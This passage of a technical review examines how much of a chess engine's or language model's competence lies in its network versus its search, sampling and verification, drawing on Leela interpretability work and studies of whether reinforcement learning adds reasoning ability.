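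Ruoss and colleagues' tournament provides real figures for this calculation. AlphaZero scored 1,777 with its policy alone and 2,470 with 400 simulations, and Leela scored 2,292 and 2,858. Leela's network therefore adds 515 points over AlphaZero's without search and 388 with it, although the second figure may include differences between the two search programs. On average, the better network adds about 450 points and search adds about 630.

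Those averages depend on what "no search" means. Both networks can also play using only their value output, by trying each legal move and choosing the one that leaves the opponent worst off. AlphaZero then scores 1,992 and Leela 2,418. Measured from these scores, the average gain from search falls to about 460, because evaluating the position after every legal move is already a small amount of search. Judging by Braun's table, a larger search budget would raise the average gain again.

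A better network's advantage can also grow with more search. In an earlier experiment by Braun, a small student network trailed its teacher by 176 Elo when both had 25 simulations per move and by 258 when both had 250. Braun concludes that deeper search amplified the teacher's advantage. This would make sense if each extra simulation uses the network again to choose a line and evaluate its final position, so that a better network gains more from the same number of simulations. The later student's gap to the full network did not widen in this way. It was 417 Elo at 10,000 simulations and 378 at 100,000, a difference well within the margin of error.

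Stockfish is another case in which the network becomes more valuable with more search. Meloni found that the old hand-written evaluator did as well as the neural one below about 700 or 800 nodes per move. At 64 million nodes, the network was worth about 100 Elo, and the old evaluator needed 16 times as many nodes to match it. Because the old evaluator ran about twice as fast, Meloni put the network's advantage at only 50–60 Elo when thinking time was equal. In Stockfish's own tests, the network gained 93 Elo in fast games and 89 in games with twice the time and eight processor threads. The tests used different conditions, and the network's advantage depends on them.

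They also depend on what the network replaced. Stockfish gained the 93 points by replacing a good hand-written evaluator with a neural one. Without any evaluator, the search would have no way to compare most of the positions it reached, and the engine would lose far more than 93 points. So whether Stockfish's neural evaluator counts as a small improvement or an essential part depends on whether it is compared with the old evaluator or with none.

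### How search ends up in the weights

A network tested without search during play still has everything it learned from search during training, which makes it hard to separate the network's contribution to the engine's strength from that of search.

Braun uses the same kind of training loop as AlphaZero. The network plays games against itself, running several hundred simulations per move. Training then moves its policy towards each move's share of the search visits and its value estimates towards the game results, and the improved network plays the next games.

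In simplified form, training reduces the following quantity for each position:

−Σ π(m) log p(m) − Σ z(k) log v(k)

Here π(m) is the share of visits that went to move m, and p(m) is the policy's probability for that move. In the second sum, k runs over win, draw and loss, z(k) is the target based on the game's result, and v(k) is the network's prediction. The first sum is smallest when the policy equals the visit shares.

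Suppose the policy gives a knight sacrifice a probability of 5%, but the search finds that it wins and spends 70% of its visits there. Training pushes the policy's 5% towards 70%. If the network generalises this to similar positions, it can find such sacrifices without searching. The next search can also start from a better guess and use its simulations to look further ahead. Google DeepMind (2017) described AlphaGo Zero, which started from completely random play, as becoming "its own teacher" through a loop of this kind.

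Braun estimates that training used about 100 billion search simulations. The network still has a rating of only 1,658 without search, so much of what those searches found did not fit into the weights or did not carry over to new positions. But search also contributed to that rating, because it supplied the moves the network learned to imitate.

One of Braun's failed experiments is good evidence that the searches matter to the learning. A controller gave less search to positions where it predicted that further search would change little. For about the same effort, the stored policies were closer on average to those of a deep search. Yet the engines trained this way ended up roughly 60–100 Elo behind. Braun suggests that the positions with little search produced targets close to what the network already predicted, so it had little to learn from them.

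In February 2026, chess programmers argued publicly about how often a project needs to run the self-play loop. One side held that a single run is enough to get close to the best existing play, and that the best play then improves so slowly that developers can train new networks on the old games for years, perhaps a decade. The other side replied that a network trained on old searches is limited by the engine that produced them. To get past that limit, developers have to run the self-play loop again by searching with the new network and training on the results.

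The evidence partly supports both sides. Ruoss and colleagues' transformer remained much weaker than the Stockfish engine it was trained on, as expected from the ceiling argument. But *Chessformer* (2026) reports a large practical gain from training on an existing engine. Its researchers distilled Leela into a transformer of a new design with 191 million parameters, and the gains in play without search carried over to the full engine. Versions of Leela with such networks then won several elite computer tournaments in which Stockfish also played. A new network may therefore be weaker on its own than the full engine it was trained on, and still produce a stronger engine when combined with search.

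### Trading training for search

If training stores some of the results of search, more training should reduce the search needed during play. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured this effect in Hex, a game in which two players race to connect opposite sides of a board. Jones trained many AlphaZero-style agents with different amounts of computation and tested them with different amounts of search. For each tenfold increase in training computation, an agent could reach the same strength with about a fifteenth of the computation during play.

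Jones had expected computation during play to be much "cheaper" than training and was surprised that one could so easily replace the other. His explanation was that a search only has to find a good move in the current position, while training has to improve the network across every position it might meet. Training is done once, though, while search is repeated at every move, so much more training is worthwhile for an engine that will play millions of games than for one that will play a single match.

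Hex has very simple rules, and Jones warned that the smooth relationships he found might not hold in other games. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) later reported that Elo also rose steadily with the logarithm of training computation in Connect Four and Pentago, two other small board games. This supports Jones's result about training, but it does not show that training and search trade off at the same rate in chess.

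## What does an inspector miss by studying the network alone?

Search can add more than a thousand Elo points to an engine, so the engine must avoid many of the bad moves that its network would choose alone. An inspector who has only the network can't tell which of the network's mistakes the engine would repeat. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) provide the most detailed example in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*. They studied the 15-layer Leela network in which Jenner and colleagues had found look-ahead, and collected 8,648 "forgotten puzzles", where the winning move is the network's first choice at some middle layer but not in its final output. With a modest amount of search, the engine plays the winning move in nearly all of them.

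### Reading a move from every layer

Sandmann and colleagues used a modified logit lens to see what Leela's network would play if it stopped early. The network rescales its activations after every step, so applying the output layer directly to a middle layer would leave out the later rescaling. The researchers instead ran the whole network with the later layers' contributions set to zero and the rescaling kept. The policy output then turned the activations of all 64 squares into a probability for each legal move. Some other versions of the logit lens train an extra translation step for each layer. That would have been a poor choice here because such a step learns to reproduce the final output, and the researchers were looking for disagreements with it.

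As a check, the researchers ran games between players that used moves read from different layers. Moves from layer 5 were rated 993, those from layer 10 were rated 1,082, and those from layer 13, the second to last, were rated 1,670. The complete network was rated 2,268. The middle layers therefore produce real chess moves, though mostly weak ones.

The preferred move also changes from layer to layer rather than gaining support steadily. In one puzzle that the network solves, Black wins by giving up a knight on g3 and then mating with a rook. Simple captures rank highest in the early layers, and a queen check that only loses the queen ranks first at layers 9 and 10. At layer 12, a quiet rook move has a probability of 52% and the knight sacrifice has 28%. The sacrifice rises to 88% in the final output.

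In a forgotten puzzle, the network favors the right move in earlier layers but not in its final output. In one of them, Black can sacrifice a rook on g4 with check and come out well ahead in material. The network gives the sacrifice a probability of 88% at layer 10, 61% at layer 13 and 12% in the final output, where two cautious rook moves get 40% and 23%. Stockfish evaluates Black as about six pawns ahead after the sacrifice and roughly level after either of the other moves.

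The solution involves a sacrifice in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, and the network's final choice is a quiet move in 68.3% of them. Nearly half of the puzzles end in checkmate, often in only two moves.

These puzzles are a narrow selection. The researchers kept only puzzles that a weaker network found hard and where the opponent's reply was fairly obvious. They also required Leela's network to give each of the player's later moves a probability above 50% once the earlier moves had been played. For comparison, 23,601 puzzles that the network solves met the first two criteria. In a broader set of 10,000 puzzles, the published figures imply that about 450 were forgotten. The same gap between middle layers and final output appears in four other Leela networks, although the researchers ran their causal tests on only one network.

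### Does look-ahead fail in these puzzles?

The network might drop the winning move because its look-ahead fails in these positions. To test this, Sandmann and colleagues repeated the three experiments that Jenner's team had run on solved puzzles.

In the patching experiment, the destination of move 3 again stood out in the middle and late layers. The researchers counted look-ahead as present when patching that square hurt the correct move more than 95% of patches to random squares did. This was true of 85.9% of the 5,597 puzzles that suited the test. In over 10% of the forgotten puzzles, cutting the connection in layer 12 that carries information from move 3's destination to move 1's destination lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5. A probe predicted move 3 with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles.

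These results are good evidence that the network contains information about the continuation and that this information raises the probability of the right move. They are weaker evidence that look-ahead made that move the top choice in a middle layer. Early layers tend to rank captures highly, and 78% of the solutions are captures, so some of the matches could be coincidence.

In a more direct test, the researchers took 2,068 puzzles where look-ahead was present and the solution still ranked first at layer 13. They cut the same connection in layer 12 and read the move from layer 13 again. The solution lost first place in 29.9% of the puzzles, compared with 9.8% when they cut the head's 4,095 other connections. Cutting a similar connection in layer 13 as well raised the figure to 44.4%. These figures are lower bounds, since the information may also travel by other routes. But for more than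 half of these puzzles, there is no direct evidence that the answer at layer 13 depended on look-ahead.

In 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles, the right move still ranks first after the last attention step. Only the feed-forward part of the final layer comes between that step and the output heads, so most of the overriding happens there.

### A preference for cautious moves

Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the late layers favour safe play, in the ordinary chess sense of protecting one's king and pieces. They measured this using terms from the hand-written evaluator of Stockfish 8. For a term c, such as the threats against one's own pieces, they calculated

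Σ p(m) × [c(after m) − c(before m)]

where the sum runs over all legal moves and p(m) is the probability that a layer gives to move m. The result is the average change in c if the layer chose the moves. Early and middle layers lean towards moves that create threats and expose the enemy king. Late layers lean more towards moves that protect their own king and reduce the opponent's threats.

To weaken this preference, the researchers first used 10,000 positions from ordinary games to find the direction in the activations that most increases the final policy's preference for reducing the opponent's threats. Then, while the network processed a puzzle, they shifted the activations of every square at layer 13 in the opposite direction.

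The push added 519 correct solutions and lost 129 on the 10,000 puzzles used to choose its strength, raising the share solved from 88.6% to 92.5%. It also recovered 71.7% of 8,595 forgotten puzzles not used in that choice. Pushing in random directions helped much less.

This is strong evidence that something like caution holds the winning moves back, though caution may not be the right name for it. In 98.3% of forgotten puzzles, the solution starts with a capture, a check or a sacrifice, so any push towards forceful moves should help. The researchers tested this alternative explanation and found that terms that track such moves tend to work better, but three of the four safety-related terms still did better than that tendency predicts.

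With steering, the network also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved before. Part of the effect must therefore be a general shift towards aggression, which suits puzzles, rather than the recovery of moves the network had already found. But steering as early as layer 2 also recovers many forgotten puzzles, and about three quarters of the resulting gain comes in the final layer, as one would expect if steering mainly weakens a late override.

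Caution is usually good in chess, and the final layer adds about 600 Elo to the network's play. Puzzles are exceptions in which an unnatural-looking move wins. Removing the final layer to recover the forgotten puzzle solutions would make the network much weaker.

### What search does with the same network

Leela's network misses some checkmates in two moves when it has to choose a move in a single pass. From these results alone, an inspector might report that Leela as a whole misses them. Sandmann and colleagues also ran the engine on the forgotten puzzles with different search budgets. They compared the normal engine with a version that took its policy from layer 13 but kept the same value output.

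| Nodes per move | Solved with the normal policy | Solved with the layer 13 policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.0% | 43.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% |
| 32 | 78.3% | 86.4% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% |
| 800 | 97.8% | 98.6% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% |

The first row shows 0% because the researchers chose puzzles where the policy's top move is wrong, and with one node the engine plays that move. A puzzle counts as solved if the engine finds the first move, even if it might go wrong later in the line.

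The improvement is still very large for so little search. In 2017, AlphaZero would have needed only a few hundredths of a second to search 2,048 nodes. With budgets like that, the final layer's bias toward cautious moves makes the engine search some extra nodes but rarely changes its move. The layer 13 policy does worse than the final layer's on puzzles that the network already solves, getting 76.7% right at one node. It gets 98.6% right at eight nodes, so a little search makes up most of the difference there too.

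Search can repair the policy's mistake because the value output usually rates the positions after each move correctly. In 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, it gives a higher chance of winning to the position after the correct move than to the position after the network's own choice. However, its estimates for the puzzle position itself do not indicate a win, averaging 21.6% for a win, 42.1% for a draw and 36.3% for a loss. After the correct move, the average chance of winning rises to 75.6%.

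An inspector who compared the network's policy and value outputs at the puzzle position would find that they agree and are both wrong. Their agreement is less surprising given that the network learned its values from the results of games, which depend on the moves played. Sandmann and colleagues averaged the values after each legal move, weighted by the policy's probabilities, and got a 23.0% chance of winning, close to the 21.6% that the network gives directly. A winning position can therefore get a low value if the player is likely to miss the win.

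The rook sacrifice on g4 shows how search overcomes this. The value output gives Black a 4.5% chance of winning before the move and 97.9% after it. On the engine's scale from −1 to +1, the position is worth about +0.98 after the sacrifice, compared with −0.73 and −0.62 after the two cautious rook moves. The policy's 12% for the sacrifice is enough for the search to try it within about its first ten visits, by a rough calculation with Lc0's default settings. After that, the sacrifice has by far the highest average value, so nearly all further visits go to it.

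Another possible cause is the training objective. If the searches that Leela's policy learned to imitate had also missed the winning moves, the network would only be reproducing what it was trained on. To test this, Sandmann and colleagues ran the search used in Leela's training, with its original settings, on each forgotten puzzle. The correct move received 93.1% of the visits on average and was the most visited move in 99.4% of the puzzles. Positions like these probably never came up in training, but if they had, training would have pushed the policy towards the solution.

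In the remaining 0.6% (49 puzzles), the training search also ranks a wrong move first. Stockfish confirms that the solution wins in all of them. In most, the value output scores the position after the solution as losing, so the search rarely visits it and never looks deep enough to correct the score.

### Raw networks in the endgame

Endgames with few pieces allow a stricter test. Databases called tablebases record the result of perfect play from every position with up to seven pieces. Sadmine, Husna and Müller used them in *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?* to count how often each engine's network, without search, chose a move that turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss.

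Across about 18 million positions with three to five pieces, Stockfish made such a mistake in 1.47% of the won positions and 1.67% of the drawn ones. Leela's figures were 1.32% and 1.07%.

The averages hide large differences between endings. With a rook against a pawn, Stockfish threw away 3.56% of the wins and Leela 1.17%. With a queen and bishop against a pawn, Stockfish threw away 0.40% and Leela 1.14%. Which network an inspector ranks higher therefore depends on which of these endings they test.

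Sadmine and colleagues then let both engines search up to 400 nodes in four sets of positions where the raw networks had differed most clearly. Both made far fewer mistakes, and the gap between them narrowed, though Leela stayed ahead. Much of the difference between the networks would therefore not show up in play.

The comparison with Stockfish is rough. The researchers set the engine to a rating of 2,850, below its full strength, so some of its mistakes may come from that setting. They also describe its network as a policy, but it only scores positions, so choosing a move with it already requires a small search. Searching 400 nodes also takes much less computation in Stockfish than in Leela.

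### Stockfish's network is trained to need a search

Stockfish's developers train its network on the assumption that quiescence search will deal with pending captures. Tomasz Sobczyk, a Stockfish developer, explained the method in January 2022 in the forum thread *Why NNUE trainer requires an online qsearch on each training position?* The training program skips any position where the king is in check or the best recorded move is a capture. This removes between 20% and 40% of the data.

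Sobczyk recalled that networks trained without this filter were about 100 Elo weaker. nkg114mc had seen a similar loss of 60–80 Elo with a simpler evaluator in a different engine. This is probably because the right score in the middle of an exchange depends on the exact order of captures. Learning this would use up a small network's capacity on something the search works out anyway.

Move A from the earlier example leaves White's queen where Black can take it. The training data for Stockfish's network leaves out such positions, and in play the search would capture the queen before using the network's score. If an inspector gives the network this position directly and it returns +3, the score will look like a serious misjudgement. An inspector who samples positions at random from ordinary games will collect many of these apparent errors.

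The filter is crude and keeps positions where a quiet move wins material a few moves later. That would explain how the network can miss a hanging queen and still give good scores for some forks and mating attacks, as Pálsson and Björnsson found. Newer versions, which receive threats directly as inputs, may do better in unsettled positions than the 2022 network.

The Alberta results are a weak test of this account. With a queen and rook against a pawn, White could capture the pawn in 87% of the positions where Stockfish's raw network made a mistake and 57.5% of those where it did not. This is consistent with the network leaving captures to the search. But with a rook against a pawn, the pattern was reversed, with the capture available in 10% of the positions with mistakes and 29% of those without.

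Stockfish also corrects the network's scores during play. NextChessMove's *Introduce static evaluation correction history* gives the developers' description of how this first worked. When a search scores a position higher or lower than its static evaluation, the engine records the difference under that position's pawn structure and uses it to adjust the static evaluations of other positions with the same pawn structure. Results from deeper searches count for more.

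Suppose the network overrates White whenever a certain chain of pawns blocks the centre. After a few searches return lower scores, the engine lowers the network's score for every position with that chain, including positions it has never searched. The original version of this correction could change a score by at most 32 of the engine's internal units, a small fraction of a pawn, so it could remove only a slight bias. It still passed a test of playing strength over 128,672 fast games.

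The engine no longer relies on pawn structure alone. A "unified" correction history made the code for separate records of pawns, minor pieces and non-pawn pieces unnecessary, and tobi437a deleted what was left of it in May 2026 (*Dev Builds » 20260519-1642*).

An engine that uses earlier search results to correct its network's scores can score the same position differently at different times. The corrections are stored in the engine's memory, not in the network's weights, so an inspector who studies only the network file will find only the uncorrected score. To reproduce the score that led to a particular move, the inspector would also need the corrections as they stood at that moment.

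### Three kinds of inspection error

One kind of error is a false alarm, where the inspector reports a fault that search removes. Most forgotten puzzles are false alarms, as are Stockfish's poor scores in the middle of an exchange. The network has the fault, but an opponent who tried to exploit it would usually fail. Whether search removes a fault depends on the search budget. With eight nodes per move, the engine still gets 46% of the forgotten puzzles wrong, and with 2,048 it gets 0.9% wrong. A report of such a fault is therefore incomplete unless it gives the budget at which the engine will run.

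An inspector can also underrate an engine because some of its abilities appear only with search. Braun's engine, for example, gained almost 1,600 Elo from search without any change to its network's weights. The forgotten puzzles are a partial exception, because the right move is visible in the network's middle layers before any search. In other positions, the winning line may not be represented at any layer. The search can still find it by trying moves and evaluating the resulting positions, and it recognises checkmate from the rules without using the network.

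Search does not correct every fault in the network, and an inspector who assumes it will makes the opposite mistake. The engine recovered 99% of the forgotten puzzles, but 71 stayed unsolved at every search budget that Sandmann and colleagues tried. Search depends on the scores it collects, so if the value output is wrong about the position after the winning move, the search is unlikely to explore that move much. Some flaws of this sort persist in much deeper searches than these.

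Component-level inspection can help separate these cases if the inspector looks at the right output. If the policy is wrong but the value output is right one move later, a small search will probably repair the mistake, whereas the mistake is more likely to last if both are wrong. This is only a guide, because in 3.0% of the forgotten puzzles, about 260, the value output did not favour the position after the correct move, yet the engine solved at least 170 of those with a 2,048-node search. The researchers had to run the search to find out which ones.

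## Where does competence lie when a language model samples, checks and searches?

Schultz and colleagues' chess experiments are the most direct link between engines and language models, because the same language model played in three ways: alone, inside an external tree search and, after further training, with a search it wrote out as text.

### One model, three ways of playing chess

When the model plays alone, it chooses the move with the highest estimated chance of winning, which it learned to estimate from Stockfish's scores. The external search uses the model with the same weights, and its rating rises with the number of simulations.

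| Simulations per move | Elo |
| --- | --- |
| None | 2,923 |
| 100 | 2,988 |
| 250 | 3,088 |
| 500 | 3,131 |
| 1,000 | 3,157 |
| 2,000 | 3,209 |

These ratings are rough because they come from a scale for fast chess, which the searching versions are too slow to play, but the gain of nearly 300 points is still clear. It is much smaller than the 1,267 points that Braun's engine gained from its first 1,000 simulations, probably because the language model starts out much stronger.

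Some of the strength comes from the line of code that turns the model's output into a single score for each move. For each move, the model gives a probability to each of 64 ranges of winning chance. Using the average as the score, instead of the most likely range, raised the rating from 2,875 to 2,923 with no change to the weights and no search.

Schultz and colleagues also ran the tree search without the model. This version treats all moves as equally promising and evaluates a position by playing random moves until the game ends. The table compares search alone, the model alone and the two combined. Both searches use 100 simulations. Each game has its own rating scale, with search alone set to 0.

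| Game | Search without the model | Model without search | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chess | 0 | 1,317 | 1,435 |
| Connect Four | 0 | 98 | 342 |
| Hex | 0 | 713 | 884 |

In chess, the model is responsible for nearly all of the strength at this budget. In Connect Four, it is only slightly better than a search based on random games, but the two together are much better than either. So even with the same model and the same search algorithm, the answer to where the competence lies depends on the task. (The middle column uses the most likely range and the last column the average, which accounts for about 50 points of the gain in chess.)

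The model also writes the position that results from a given move, a job that ordinary engines leave to exact code, so the chess search can run without a separate program for the rules. It was almost never wrong on puzzle positions and was wrong 0.4% of the time on randomly generated boards. At a 0.4% error rate, a search with 2,000 calls would contain about eight wrong boards. The search program discards outputs that it cannot parse, but it cannot detect a wrong board in the right format.

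The model needed 20,000 further training steps, partly on minimax trees with Stockfish's scores, to write out its own search. It then produced a tree of the requested depth and width in 99.6% of 5,980 positions, and its rating rose as the trees got larger. The weights are the same for small and large trees, so the gain must come from the extra writing. A comparison with the original model is harder to interpret because the further training may also have improved the model's judgement.

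Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, gave the network some control over how much search to do. Their chess transformer, Allie, learned from 91 million human games to predict the next move, the result and how long a person would think. A search program then runs simulations in proportion to the predicted thinking time, averaging 50 per move. Allie was meant to match each opponent's strength, and across players rated from 1,000 to 2,600 the average gap was only 49 Elo. Against opponents rated 2,500, this version came much closer to their level than versions with no search or with the same average budget spread evenly. Allie's network therefore has some useful information about which positions need calculation, but a search program must act on it to improve the moves.

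### The arithmetic of sampling and checking

For a system that samples many answers and checks them, the odds of success are easy to calculate. If each sample has a probability p of being correct, the chance that k independent samples include at least one correct answer is

1 − (1 − p)^k

Researchers call this pass@k, or coverage. With p = 5% and k = 64, it is 96%.

The user only sees one answer, though, so the system also has to pick out a correct one. Suppose the verifier accepts every correct answer and a fraction f of the wrong ones, and the system returns a random accepted answer. The probability that an accepted answer is correct is

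p / (p + (1 − p) × f)

With p = 5% and f = 5%, an accepted answer is correct about 51% of the time. Wrong answers are 19 times as common as right ones, so a verifier that accepts one wrong answer in twenty accepts almost as many wrong answers as right ones. If f is 0.1%, an accepted answer is correct 98% of the time. The whole system succeeds slightly less often, about 95% of the time, because sometimes none of the 64 samples is correct.

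| Correct per sample | Wrong answers accepted | Samples | Coverage | System succeeds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 5% | 64 | 96% | 51% |
| 5% | 0.1% | 64 | 96% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 64 | 6% | 6% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 4,096 | 98% | 50% |

The first two rows use the same model, but the better verifier nearly doubles the system's success rate. More samples would not help in the first row because the verifier's mistakes already limit the system. The last row shows why hard problems need better verifiers. A verifier that works very well when one answer in twenty is correct will, with the same error rates, accept about as many wrong answers as right ones when only one in a thousand is correct.

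Two of the assumptions are optimistic. One is that the model has a 5% chance of solving each problem. A model that always solves 5% of the problems and never solves the others also averages 5%, but its coverage stays at 5% however many samples it draws. Real verifiers may also accept the same wrong answer every time, which can do more harm when the system returns the highest-scoring answer instead of a random accepted one.

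### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

So far p has been fixed, but reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a standard way to train reasoning models, changes it. The model writes several answers to a problem, a checker marks each one right or wrong, and training makes the right ones more likely. This stores the results of a search in the weights, as AlphaZero's training does.

In a common version called GRPO, each answer's weight in the update is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If one answer out of eight is right, it gets a weight of about +2.6 and each wrong one gets about −0.4. If all eight are wrong, every weight is zero. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that the model then gets no learning signal from the problems it can't yet solve.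 This is one reason to suspect that such training mostly makes existing abilities easier to sample.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models trained with reinforcement learning with their base models on maths, code and visual problems. A problem counted as solved if any sample was correct. The trained models did better with one sample per problem, but the base models overtook them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of samples. On one maths benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when both had 128 samples. In one training run, accuracy on the training problems with one sample rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved with 256 samples fell.

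A base model with hundreds of tries could produce this result by guessing the final answers to maths problems, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest ones. In one set, the base model solved 25 such problems, and for 24 of them at least one sample had valid reasoning. The same result also appeared in coding, where passing all the tests by luck is very hard.

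Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, went further and tried to get the benefits of reinforcement learning from the base model without further training or a verifier. Their method favours whole answers to which the model gives a high probability, by trying to sample each answer x in proportion to p(x)^4, where p(x) is the model's probability for x.

This differs from the usual approach of lowering the "temperature", which sharpens the choice of each token separately. Suppose an answer can start in two ways. The first start leads to one possible answer, with probability 0.4, and the second leads to three, with probability 0.2 each. Squaring the probabilities of the two starts gives 0.4² = 0.16 and 0.6² = 0.36, which favours the second. Squaring the probabilities of whole answers gives 0.4² = 0.16 for the first start and 3 × 0.2² = 0.12 for the second, which favours the first.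 Sharpening whole answers takes into account where each start leads, a little like a chess search that evaluates a move by its continuations.

The model can't list every possible answer, so the sampler works by revision. It writes a block of text, picks a random point in what it has written so far, and rewrites everything after that point. It then keeps either the old or the new version, with a preference for the one that the model finds more probable. It makes ten such attempts per block, which takes about nine times as many tokens as writing the answer once. Karan and Du report these results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B:

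| Method | Maths problems (MATH500) | Coding problems (HumanEval) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base model, ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% |
| Base model, low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% |
| Base model, Karan and Du's sampler | 74.8% | 57.3% |
| After reinforcement learning on maths | 78.5% | 53.7% |

On the maths problems, lowering the temperature alone produces two thirds of the gain from reinforcement learning, and the sampler produces 87% of it. Much of the apparent new ability was therefore already available from the base model's weights. The coding comparison is less convincing because the reinforcement learning used only maths problems. With many attempts per problem, the sampler solves as many problems as the base model, and the trained model solves fewer.

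### Knowing how and knowing when

Even if a base model can carry out each kind of reasoning step, it may not use each one at the right time. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tested this by building a hybrid of a base model and its trained version. They sorted the trained model's reasoning into 5 to 15 categories and, for each category, found a direction in the base model's activations that produces that kind of reasoning. In the hybrid, the base model writes the answer while the trained model runs alongside it. When their next-token predictions differ, the trained model's activations determine which direction to add.

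For models trained with reinforcement learning, the hybrid closed about 76% of the gap between the base and trained models on maths, while changing only about 5–12% of the tokens. For models trained by distillation, which means imitating a stronger model's reasoning, it closed only 11%. Those hybrids had the same kind of help from a trained model, so that help alone can't explain the 76%. The difference fits Yue and colleagues' finding that distillation does increase coverage.

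But the hybrid needs the trained model to decide at every token whether to intervene. Choosing the right step at the right time is a large part of solving a problem, and the base model does not do this reliably alone. The experiment is good evidence that reinforcement learning reuses existing mechanisms, but weaker evidence that it adds no ability.

In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) found much the same in a more controlled setting. They invented an arithmetic task with relabelled numbers and trained three versions of a small model to solve it. One worked forwards, one worked backwards, and one chose between the two methods at random. All three started at about 80% accuracy. After reinforcement learning on longer problems, the forwards-only version levelled off at around 60% and the backwards-only version at around 50%. The version taught both methods reached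 at least 95%, mainly because it learned which method suited which problem. None of the versions developed a method it hadn't been taught.

Other small experiments also show that models can often produce correct solutions before reinforcement learning. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looked at 29 school maths problems that a model got right only after training, and the base model solved all of them within 64 samples. Much of the early gain came from learning the expected answer format. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (Bangera and Gupta, 2026) followed a one-billion-parameter model through 13 training checkpoints. Its accuracy with one sample rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, and probes for reasoning errors worked about equally well throughout. Its coverage with 256 samples also rose, from 94.5% to 96.9%, so reinforcement learning does not always narrow what a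 model can solve.

### Evidence of new abilities

The clearest counterexample comes from *RL Grokking Recipe*, in which Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) turned an old puzzle game about sorting robots into a small programming language that no model could have seen in training. On one family of puzzles, a model with 4 billion parameters failed all 128 attempts at each of 100 test problems. After 12,800 failures and no successes, its average success rate was very probably below 0.03%.

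Ordinary reinforcement learning failed as well, since there were no successes to reward. The researchers then gave partial credit for each test case that a program passed. This soon stopped helping, but by then the model occasionally produced a complete solution. When they switched back to rewarding only complete solutions, the success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps and then jumped to nearly 100%.

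It is more reasonable to say that the model gained an ability than that the base model already had it, because nobody could have found the correct programs by drawing a realistic number of samples from the base model. A sceptic could say that the base model must have given these programs some tiny probability, but that is true of any text. The partial credit was essential, so some of the information the model needed came from the test suite.

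Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for the falling coverage that Yue and colleagues saw, in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*. If a model solves a problem once in eight tries, its coverage with 256 samples is already practically 100%. Further training on that problem can't raise coverage, but it can make the model's answers less varied, so that the model misses rare solutions to other problems. In their experiments, training from the fifth to the twentieth pass through the data raised one-sample accuracy from 37.3% to 37.7% and lowered coverage from 75.2% to 70.6%.

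They also found that some problems the base model had missed in 256 samples became solvable during ordinary training, although more problems went the other way. Some of these changes could be due to chance. A problem with a success rate of one in 500 has a 40% chance of being solved in 256 samples, so it can be missed in one test and solved in the next even if the model stays the same. Stronger evidence comes from training only on problems with no successes in eight tries, which raised coverage on difficult benchmarks above the base model's.

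Cai and colleagues got a larger gain by using a teacher's solutions. In each of three rounds, they picked 20 problems near the limit of what a model could solve, trained the model on the teacher's solutions, and then continued with reinforcement learning. Across five models, coverage with 256 samples rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points, while it fell by 0.5 points with ordinary reinforcement learning. The new solutions may have come from the teacher, so the result is closer to distillation than to discovery.

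Longer training may also matter. Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary*, argue that early training mostly strengthens good answers that the model already samples often. Once the model is nearly certain to give these answers, rarer and better ones can become more likely. This account could explain both sides' findings, though the clearest demonstration of the two stages is in a toy model with a few possible actions.

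Much of the remaining disagreement is about what should count as a new ability. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the base model gets each of them right half the time. It will solve the whole problem about once in 1,000 tries, so 256 samples will usually miss it. If training raises the model's accuracy on each step to 95%, it will solve the problem about 60% of the time. It has learned no new kind of step, but it can now do something it almost never did before. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) defends this view of reinforcement learning, and *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) adds that the combined skill appears only if the model has already mastered the parts.

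Studies of a model's internal features don't settle the question either. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identified 13 features that appeared only after training and took them as evidence of new reasoning abilities. But two of them could just as well reflect habits of style, since one responds to a standard phrase for announcing the final answer and the other to the words "we can write".

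The evidence suggests that when a model trains briefly on problems it can sometimes solve, it mainly becomes more reliable at solving them. New abilities seem to need something more, such as partial credit, a teacher, or practice that combines simpler skills. These experiments used models with at most 32 billion parameters, often far fewer, so they are weak evidence of how much the largest models would gain from longer training.

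### Systems with exact checkers

An exact checker makes f practically zero, so a system can safely make an enormous number of attempts. In 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved three of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. It writes proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a program can check every step, and finds them with an AlphaZero-style search. The checker guarantees only that a proof fits the formal statement. People had translated the problems into Lean by hand, and the checker would not have detected a mistake in the translation.

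The ten-step problem shows why a system might search through steps instead of sampling whole solutions. With 1,000 complete attempts, the base model writes 10,000 steps and has a 62% chance of at least one correct solution. If a checker could recognise each correct step, ten tries per step would give a 99% chance of success, and the model would write at most 100 steps. Search can therefore improve results greatly even with a modest model and a modest number of tokens.

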